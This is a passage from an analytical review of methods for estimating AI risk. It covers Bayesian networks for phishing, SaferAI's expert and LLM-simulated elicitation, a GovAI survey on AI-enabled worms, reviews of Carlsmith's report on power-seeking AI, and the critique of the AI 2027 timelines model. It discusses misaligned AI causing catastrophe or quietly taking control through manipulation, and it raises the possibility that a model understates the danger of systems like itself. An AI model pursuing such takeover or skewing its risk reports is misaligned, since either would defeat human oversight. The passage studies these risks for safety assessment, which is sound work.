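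Soares concedes that this applies to his own list. If people turn out to be competent enough to solve one of the problems, they will probably be better at the others too, so survival is more likely than the product of the probabilities. Suppose three things must go right and each has a 30% chance. If they are independent, all three go right 2.7% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that companies and governments handle AI competently. If they do, each thing goes right 90% of the time, and if they don't, each goes right 15% of the time. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but all three now go right about 15% of the time, more than five times as often as when they were independent.

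A model with n inputs has n(n−1)/2 pairs of inputs, so Carlsmith's six premises form 15 pairs. Even judging every pair correctly may not reveal how all the inputs depend on each other. Suppose A and B are independent with a 50% chance each, and C happens whenever A and B both happen or both fail. Every pair of these events is independent, but all three happen together 25% of the time, while multiplying their probabilities gives 12.5%.

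An analyst would need 1,023 probabilities to fully describe ten yes-or-no events and the dependence between them, more than any panel of experts could supply. Jackson and colleagues regard the effort of modeling dependence as a strong practical argument for using fewer inputs. This is sensible, but an expert who estimates several merged steps as one still has to account for the dependence between them, and does so mentally rather than in an explicit calculation.

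### Chains and networks

A Bayesian network is a compromise between assuming independence and estimating every combination. It is a diagram in which each variable (a node) has arrows from the variables that directly influence it (its parents). The analyst gives a probability for each state of a node under each combination of its parents' states. If ten yes-or-no variables have at most two parents each, the network needs at most 40 probabilities instead of 1,023. It needs fewer because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

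In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues sketch such a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Its variables include how well an AI system writes and how well technical filters block emails. The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the outcome's probabilities might look in a simplified version.

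| AI writing skill | Email filtering | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| High | Weak | 50% |
| High | Strong | 20% |
| Low | Weak | 20% |
| Low | Strong | 5% |

Suppose the AI's writing skill has a 60% chance of being high, and filtering has a 70% chance of being strong. Weighting each row by its probability gives a 21% chance that the employee opens the email. If a test shows that skill is high, the analyst drops the last two rows and the chance rises to 29%.

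Analysts can also use the network to infer which conditions most likely contributed to an observed attack. For example, if an employee has opened a malicious email, the probability that the filtering was weak rises from 30% to 54%.

In a second step, the attacker talks the employee into revealing a password. This works 60% of the time if the AI writes well and 20% if it writes badly, or 44% on average. Multiplying 21% by 44% gives about 9%, but the network gives 11%, because an opened email is a sign that the AI writes well. A chain would also give 11% if the analyst used 53% for the second step, which is its probability once the first has happened. The network's advantage is that it calculates the 53%, which the analyst would otherwise have to guess.

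Like the phishing network, the cyber models of Murray and colleagues use simple Bayesian networks, but the two are used to answer different questions. The cyber models start from particular attacks, while the phishing network starts from the conditions that affect many attacks.

| | Scenario chains | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| What it follows | The steps of one kind of attack | The variables that affect a whole class of attacks |
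| Main result | Expected damage per year | Probability that risk has crossed a stated limit |
| Defenses | Mostly fixed | Variables in the network |
| Main weakness | Leaves out attacks nobody selected | Needs many probabilities that nobody has measured |

The phishing network is only an illustration, so nobody can yet check whether the two approaches agree about phishing. Even with a finished network, an analyst would first have to convert expected damage into the probability of crossing a limit, or the reverse.

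A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Each yes-or-no parent also doubles the number of rows in a node's probability table, so a node with ten such parents needs 1,024 rows. Nodes that allow only success or failure leave out partial successes.

Filling in the tables also takes judgment. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which automated phishing emails got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI system detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Both results are relevant to the network, but the first suggests that AI helps attackers and the second that it helps defenders. No standard method exists for turning such results into the rows of a table.

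They also propose several tests of a finished network. Reviewers can check whether its arrows match what is known about real attacks and whether important variables are missing. They can also give it only data from before a known incident and see whether it predicts that incident. One candidate is a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. This would be a demanding test of structure, because a network built on the assumption that such attacks need skilled people would fail whatever its other inputs were. But the reviewers would know the outcome in advance, so they would have to avoid building the network around it.

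### Several models at once

No single structure is clearly right, so analysts can use several, as the workshop's experts expected. One reason to use several is that different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a limit needs a model that is precise near that limit, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that shows where each safeguard acts.

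Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should raise confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. They also think the ranking of options can be more useful than the totals. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage and still both rank one defense above another, which may be all a decision requires.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Suppose two models each have a 30% chance of being wrong about whether a risk exceeds some limit. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 16% of the time. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 25% chance of being false and makes both models wrong if it is, but their errors are otherwise independent. If each model's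 total chance of error is still 30%, they are wrong about 28% of the time when they agree, which is only slightly better than relying on one model.

Rankings have the same weakness. The cyber models all assume that attackers get past the safeguards on an AI system, so any number of models with that assumption could rank the same defense first without including safeguards in the comparison.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, is a serious attempt to combine different kinds of argument. Readers enter their own values for Carlsmith's premises or select those of people who reviewed his report. They then decide how much weight to give his chain relative to the "outside view", meaning evidence from comparable cases. That evidence includes what happened when more capable species displaced others, how often past predictions of human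 extinction were wrong, and how well people have forecast new technologies.

The weights can matter as much as the inputs. If a reader gets 5% from the chain and 20% from the outside view, the weighted average is about 9% when the chain counts three times as much, and 12.5% when the two count equally. Participants in a later workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which give the outside view more weight than the default does. No data can settle this choice, but the model shows it openly and lets readers change it. Its creators also warn against counting the arguments on each side, because many of them rest on the same assumptions.

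Those workshop participants also found problems that adjusting the sliders could not fix. Carlsmith's fourth step requires AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage, but an AI could take control quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without causing that much damage. His third step says that safe systems are much harder to build, which could be true even if some developers succeed in building them. The later steps then have to cover both a world where safe AI helps with defense and one where no safe AI exists. Some participants wanted to split the third step in two. They also thought that Carlsmith's structure leans toward optimism, but that replacing it with the reversed chain would lean toward pessimism.

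The creators had the same concern and suggested comparing detailed models of both kinds. Carlsmith's chain is the only detailed model in theirs, so readers can switch between people's estimates and between broad arguments, but not between two detailed accounts of how a catastrophe would happen.

One case cited as evidence that shared models can settle disputes is a long argument over what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. It involved 22 organizations, including oil companies, environmental groups and fishermen. After analysts introduced a model that let the organizations discuss specific assumptions, 20 of the 22 agreed on the same plan. The case is encouraging, but people can inspect an oil platform and the sea life around it, and they can't inspect a catastrophe that has not happened.

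So far, the published estimates of existential risk described here do little to confirm one another, because *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the essay on timing and the interactive model all start from Carlsmith's steps. If he left out an important route to catastrophe, most of them probably did too, and averaging their results would not correct the omission. A better test would be to have separate teams model the same risk without seeing his work, then compare the steps they chose.

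## Asking other experts to estimate the same quantities

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of benchmark exercises in which separate teams modeled the same nuclear risk. In the first, about ten teams calculated how likely the backup feedwater system of a French nuclear plant was to fail. They all had the same plans, but their answers differed by more than a factor of ten. Much of the spread came from their fault trees, the diagrams that show which combinations of small failures would disable the whole system. When the organizers gave every team the same fault tree and failure rates, the answers were close. In a later exercise, 15 teams estimated how often plant operators would make mistakes. Their answers differed by orders of magnitude, even among teams using the same method.

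In independent re-estimation, people other than the authors estimate the same quantity or re-run the same model without relying on the authors' answer. This shows how much of a result depends on who produced it.

Analysts disagree even when they have plenty of data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of soccer matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly triple the odds (2.93). The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in their estimates.

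Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) did the same with brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. Seventy teams tested nine hypotheses, and no two processed the data the same way. On five hypotheses, between about a fifth and two fifths of the teams reported an effect, while the rest reported none.

Any of these teams could have published its result alone, with a margin of error that would have covered only the uncertainty left after the team had made its own choices. A reader of a single AI risk model likewise sees the result of only one set of choices, and the modelers had far less data than the soccer analysts.

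### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review Carlsmith's report and to give their own probabilities for the steps in his argument. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) links to 12 of these reviews, two of them anonymous, with his replies. The reviewers include philosophers, AI researchers and a forecaster. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

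The reviewers' totals run from far below 1% to about 77%, which is Soares's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows how much of the gap between him and Carlsmith comes from each of their three premises, on a log scale.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 9% |
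| Safe systems are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Misaligned systems then cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 55% |

If the two men agreed on every question about when powerful AI will arrive, their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 13. New evidence or a longer argument would help most on whether people could stop misaligned systems once they exist.

Reviewers can reach a very low total without disagreeing much at any one step, because small differences multiply. A reviewer who halved all six of Carlsmith's probabilities would get 0.08%.

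These reviews are good evidence that informed people disagree about the inputs. The reviewers had seen Carlsmith's numbers, which tends to pull estimates together, and their totals still ended up this far apart. The reviews are a much weaker test of the structure, because the reviewers had read his argument and were mostly answering questions about his steps, though one of them, like Soares, objected to listing the steps to catastrophe instead of the steps to safety. The average of the reviews means little, since Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask.

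In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy also told reviewers that some of the claims were imprecise and that it wanted only a rough sense of their views. Two reviewers could therefore give different probabilities because they had understood a claim differently. Readers of the published summary had the same trouble. One asked for the exact questions and had to guess that "timelines" referred to 2070.

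In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected further reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They answered almost the same survey, plus a question about the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith published their median answers and a spreadsheet of each person's numbers and comments.

### SaferAI's panel

SaferAI's version of a Delphi study is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts give reasons for their answers, and superforecasters run the discussion between the two rounds. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried the protocol on one benchmark and one parameter, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

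The cyber models from December 2025 are much larger, with nine scenarios that range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. They generally include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

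Two benchmarks connect the steps to AI. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The experts estimate each parameter at several levels of task difficulty, so an analyst can later use a new system's test scores to look up its estimated risk without consulting the panel again.

Asking other experts takes a lot of work. The human panel covered one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware. The scenario has ten parameters and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to supply up to 50 sets of estimates and then revise them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about the project, reports that this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Only nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached agreed to take part, so the panel may overrepresent people who already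 find the subject important.

In the models, expected damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers have the best AI of late 2025, with the largest rise in phishing. Damage rises further if attackers have a system that can do every task in both benchmarks. Only the ransomware scenario uses human estimates, so the comparison across scenarios depends on simulated experts.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain. For each expert, the analysts calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with distance, and one near 0 that the two were unrelated. The nine experts' correlations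 ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. This tests consistency rather than accuracy, because an expert who disagrees with the group may be right and have good grounds for a narrow range. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about giving every expert's range the same weight.

Some answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated that a parameter's value with AI would be only a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty, which implies that a far more capable AI system would be no more useful to criminals. On a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably shift the average.

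### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. Murray and colleagues compared these simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%.

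Small differences of this kind compound. If the simulated experts' estimate of each of the model's three quantities were half the human figure, the total would be an eighth as large. If each estimate were 70% lower, the total would be about one thirty-seventh as large. In the actual comparison, the two groups' probability estimates were close, but the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

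The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but each one's answers were less consistent. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system, even though the prompt stated that the system could also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant each task looked, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which would have made it easier to keep their answers consistent.

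Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplies the estimates, and its score on Cybench, 55% of the tasks, helps define "current AI" in the risk models. Language models also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and a human expert checked some of them. An error that language models share could therefore affect the estimates, the definition of "current AI" and the difficulty ranking, and the parts of the risk model would still be consistent with one another.

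The model may have given low estimates because it learned to give cautious figures when a question has no documented answer, and Murray and colleagues observe that it resembles the more conservative human experts. It may also understate the danger of AI systems like itself. Nothing in the results shows that it does, but the comparison can't rule this out because it used only one language model. Running the same prompts on systems from several developers would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the low figures are peculiar to Claude, although it wouldn't reveal a bias that they all share.

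The five personas also draw on the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five human experts. The narrow spread of their estimates makes the result look more certain than it is.

As a precaution, SaferAI tested simulated panels on cybersecurity benchmarks where the true answers are known. This is a useful check, but predicting test scores well doesn't show that a system can predict how many people will turn to crime. A human expert also checked all the simulated values for implausible ones. That should catch absurd answers, though probably not a consistent underestimate, and the published results still include scenarios in which AI makes attackers less effective. Simulated experts seem most useful for finding which parameters deserve a human panel's time. They are a poor basis for a published total until someone has compared them with humans on more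 than one scenario.

### A survey on computer worms

Researchers at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, asked people to estimate both the parts of a model and the total. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and focused on those that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

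Both used leaked code that an American intelligence agency had developed. Halstead and Righetti call such code an elite exploit, meaning that it takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. They argue that writing one is by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm. Their main question was how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit in three months. They asked respondents to assume that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards.

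They invited 33 people. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the first round, in July and August 2025. In the second, around the new year, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered. Respondents were paid about $700 on average. They received a 16-page summary of the research, which omitted the authors' own estimates to avoid anchoring them. Respondents never discussed their answers, which kept the answers independent but left misunderstandings uncorrected.

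The table shows their median answers to two questions about the total. The first figure in each pair is for a world where AI improves no further, and the second is for one where AI can help write elite exploits.

| Question about 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack doing at least $10 billion of damage | 12% → 41% | 5% → 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

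The two groups disagree about the level of risk but agree fairly well that AI would multiply it by roughly three to five. The risk model combines estimates of attackers' ability and willingness with the authors' own damage figures, and gives an increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Respondents also compared three ways of releasing such a system. The first was to let anyone download it without safeguards. The second was to keep it on the developer's servers and train it to refuse requests for exploits. The third was to give four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers a four-month head start before releasing it to everyone. The median respondent in each group thought that the second and third options would reduce the risk compared with the first, but respondents disagreed a lot about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough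 to fix the flaws, or thought that releasing the system afterward would undo most of the benefit. Others expected skilled attackers to get around the safeguards or steal the system. Halstead and Righetti conclude that it is unclear which policy is best.

The survey's forecasts of when AI will reach the stated level of ability also look poor already. The median expert expected 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, but by April 2026 Claude Mythos was far better at writing exploits than earlier systems. Halstead and Righetti don't think the definition has been met, because no version without strong safeguards is public, but they now call both forecasts conservative. The median forecast of a well-chosen group can be years out, though this doesn't show that the survey's damage estimates are wrong.

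### What a pooled figure hides

Halstead and Righetti report that experts broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly on particular parameters. Their figures for attackers' willingness show the extent of the disagreement. Each figure is the chance that at least one attacker of that type would launch a destructive worm in a given year if it could. The last row is a rough calculation that multiplies each group's median answers together, using the study's formula and the estimated ability of attackers without better AI.

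| Type of attacker | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| **Chance of a major attack in a year** | **4%** | **38%** | **26%** |

The authors' and experts' estimates in the last row differ by a factor of about nine, so they agree within an order of magnitude. The experts and superforecasters also disagree about where the risk comes from. The experts attribute nearly four fifths of it to the largest state teams, while the superforecasters attribute about a sixth to those teams and about 40% to small groups of hackers. A government that saw only the pooled figure wouldn't know whether to spend on diplomacy or policing.

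Some of the agreement also comes from how the estimates were made. The authors supplied the damage figures for everyone, so the groups could not disagree about them in the risk model. The authors also moved their own estimates toward the survey answers on several measures of ability where the evidence was weak. This was reasonable, since the respondents may well have known more, but it means the authors' total is no longer an independent check on the panel's.

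Pooling can also produce a figure that nobody believes. Suppose half of a panel thinks safeguards would remove 80% of the risk, because most attackers would be amateurs, and the other half thinks they would remove none, because states would steal the system. The average is 40%, and no one on the panel could give a reason for it. The individual answers are more useful because they show that the decision depends on who the attackers would be, which people can investigate.

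Analysts should publish each expert's answers and reasons. Readers can then pool the answers differently, or leave out an expert who seems to have misread the question. Including a label for each expert also lets readers see whether the same people are pessimistic about every step, which affects the total when the steps are multiplied. The reasons help readers tell disagreements about the facts from cases where two experts gave different numbers because they imagined different events.

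Some experts will be less candid if their names appear, and a few will refuse, as Carlsmith's economist did. Labels such as "Expert 4" solve most of this problem, though colleagues in a small field may still recognize one another's arguments.

### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* made the more radical objection that experts would do better if SaferAI described the AI system to them and asked what yearly damage to expect, rather than asking about the parts of the model. The commenter expected people who know the field to allow for things the model leaves out, such as how criminals and defenders respond to a very profitable kind of attack.

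SaferAI replied that experts had told it narrow questions were easier to answer and to agree on. The commenter thought this was a bad reason to use them, because if experts agree on every part but would disagree about the total, they actually disagree about the model that connects the parts, which the organizers chose. This seems right. Experts may agree easily on narrow questions only because nobody asked them the harder question of how the parts fit together.

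SaferAI's other replies are stronger. Experts who answer one broad question may each be picturing a different scenario without anyone knowing. A defender also can't tell from a single overall estimate which step to work on. SaferAI cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that breaking a question down improves the estimates, but acknowledged that they are old and may not apply to models of this kind.

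In the worm survey, estimates of damage depended heavily on how the question was asked. Halstead and Righetti used the experts' answers about a $10 billion attack to calculate an expected damage of $2.4 billion a year without better AI. When the experts instead assigned probabilities to different amounts of total damage, the result was $15 billion. For superforecasters, the two figures were about $1 billion and $10 billion. The second question covers all worms, not only the first big one, but they doubt that this explains the difference, because the largest attacks should account for most of the harm.

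Tiny probabilities explain at least part of it. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, and nobody has the evidence to tell 0.1% from 0.01%. Respondents could correct the totals calculated from their answers, so the arithmetic can't be the only explanation. Halstead and Righetti still found these baseline totals implausible and put more weight on their other methods.

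The answers about the parts were not clearly more accurate. Multiplying the medians gives a 38% or 26% chance of a major worm attack each year. The historical rate for attacks that did at least $1 billion of damage is about 13%, but that is based on only two attacks, and the expert estimates come from just four people.

Two studies of biological risk allow a rough comparison between building an estimate from parts and asking directly about the overall risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes the first approach and concludes that certain AI abilities might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar medians. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* takes the second approach, reporting a survey of 46 experts and 22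 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. The estimated risk rises nearly sevenfold in the first study and fivefold in the second.

This agreement is encouraging, but the two studies define the epidemic and the AI abilities differently, so some of it may be luck. Experts in a small field have also often read the same papers, so they may share the same mistakes.

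Asking experts for both the total and the factors that multiply to it is better than asking for only one, because a mismatch shows that something is wrong with the model or with the experts' intuitions. SaferAI would like to do this and use the direct estimates of the total to find where its models are unrealistic, but so far it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts. Anyone who does it should ask for the total first, because experts who have already seen what their answers multiply to may just repeat that number.

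## Re-running a published model: the AI 2027 timelines forecast

When modelers publish their code, a reviewer can run the model to test whether the published number follows from the stated assumptions. Asking a panel of experts for new estimates can't check this. The AI 2027 timelines forecast was tested this way in 2025, and the critique, the modelers' corrections and several later versions of the model are public.

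*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. It was written by members and collaborators of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, AI takes over the coding work of AI research in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplies the model behind that date.

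The AI 2027 timelines forecast estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to be good at deciding which experiments to run.

### Two methods

The first method extrapolates the growth in AI systems' time horizons, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long the horizon must become and how fast it will grow. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals, and a one-year horizon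 means 2,000 hours of work.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time the horizon now takes to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster, stay the same or get slower | 45%, 45%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% |
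| How much a superhuman coder speeds up research on algorithms | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) |

Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven months that METR's data gave for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it gave for the period since 2024. The model adds a few months for AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems internally than the public has. It also shortens the timeline by assuming that AI will increasingly help with AI research.

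The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI will score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and then how long it will need to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, which involves huge codebases and little automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress, compared with almost 75 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also took part.

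Lifland's median date was 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second, while Jurkovic's was 2027 with both. FutureSearch used only the second and got 2032. All three then adjusted their answers for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics, which moved Lifland's median to 2030, Jurkovic's to 2028 and FutureSearch's to 2033. None of these medians was earlier than 2027, the year in the title, and most were later. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

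### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, the blogger and computational physicist titotal went through the forecast's roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland and Jurkovic had described their faster-than-exponential curve only in words, saying that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so titotal derived the equation.

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The second doubling takes T₀(1 − α), the third takes T₀(1 − α)², and so on. Adding up this series gives the time t needed for n doublings:

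t = T₀(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

After n doublings, the horizon is H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the first three doublings take 4.5, 4.05 and 3.65 months, or 12.2 months in total. As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total time t never exceeds T₀/α, which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

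The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential, before any speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million years |

The curves are almost the same for the first year, so a year of new data would barely distinguish them. When titotal used the faster one to calculate the horizon in 2030, after the end of the 45 months, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

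The simulation stops once the horizon is long enough, so it never produces such an answer. But the faster curve still heads to infinity at a nearby date, which makes other inputs matter much less. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the wait on the exponential curve but only eight on the faster one, because the last doublings take so little time.

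A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had shown this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. An AI system that could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds would be useless, yet the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, probably because about half the simulations used the other curves. On the faster curve alone, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays reaching Lifland's threshold by only eight months.

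The code also set α to 10% in every simulation. The curve reaches Lifland's threshold in 51 months if α is 5%, and in 28 months if it is 15%. Readers could not have told from the wide range of dates in the results that this input never varied.

### What else the code revealed

Titotal also ran the model backward to check whether it gave sensible values for the past. The model assumes that AI already makes research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast, and that this multiplier rises as a superhuman coder gets closer. For past years, the formula gave multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. By titotal's calculation, it implied that AI progress was now about two thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

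In the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. The simulation instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, earlier than the curve suggested. The only reason the write-up gave for departing from the curve was that the curve probably overestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to choose later dates.

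The curve was weak evidence in any case, because an S-shaped curve needs a ceiling and early data rarely show where it is. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year. But every ceiling they tried was above the target of 1.5, and titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data too, the resulting curve implied that scores had almost stopped rising. Titotal didn't believe that either, but it shows that the data couldn't determine the ceiling.

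After this step, the second method also used a shorter doubling time, with a median of about three months, partly because doublings might be getting faster. The code applied the shorter time to every simulation, including those in which doublings were supposed to stay the same length.

The most public error was in a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed a curve rising past METR's data points. The caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and its code did not produce the curve. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. By then Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had called it AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted that a new result was consistent with it, though he said it was far too early to be sure. Lifland then compared the curve with real runs of the model and agreed that it wasn't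 representative.

A reviewer's findings need checking as much as a modeler's, and this critique contained a mistake. Titotal first wrote that the write-up left out the hand-entered RE-Bench dates and called this a falsehood, but the dates were in a table that titotal had missed. Titotal corrected the post and apologized, but still thought the write-up gave readers the impression that the fitted curve fed the simulation. That objection seems fair, since the section was mostly about the curve.

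### Six curves through the same points

Correcting these errors would still have left the choice of curve uncertain. METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one had reached infinity while the other was still at a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why it fits the data, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

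| Assumption about the trend | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid 2026 | Mid 2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, including help from AI | Mid 2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth since 2024 continues | Mid 2027 | Mid 2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently | Mid 2029 | Mid 2031 |
| METR's long-term trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

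Some of these curves fit only if the reader accepts a reason to ignore the earliest points, and titotal endorsed none of the six. The table shows that someone who already expected a particular date could find a respectable curve to support it, but not that the six are equally likely. The AI Futures Project later said it liked this part of the critique.

### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for criticism of its model. It paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had suggested a separate set of improvements in the spring. It replied to titotal briefly at first and at length in late 2025, acknowledging several of the errors but rejecting the verdict that the model was "bad".

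The backward run had exposed a bug. Suppose the research multiplier is 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. For the halfway value, the code took the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part of each multiplier above 1 this way and then add the 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The simulated AI systems therefore sped up research far too much, far too early. Fixing the error delayed the median by about nine months and stopped the multiplier from falling below 1 in the past.

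Titotal had blamed an unjustified equation, which was a reasonable guess. The write-up said only that the rate of progress "goes up exponentially", which describes both versions. It didn't give the equation, so an outsider couldn't have known whether the code was wrong or the forecasters had chosen a strange formula.

Johnson's suggestions changed the forecast more than titotal's, although far fewer people heard about them. Lifland put them into the model in May 2025, which moved the median of his first method from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change, which added 13 months by itself, was to allow for diminishing returns, meaning each further improvement in software takes more research than the last. Titotal had considered it crazy not to let α vary, but doing so added only one month to the median, although α can still change a single run a lot.

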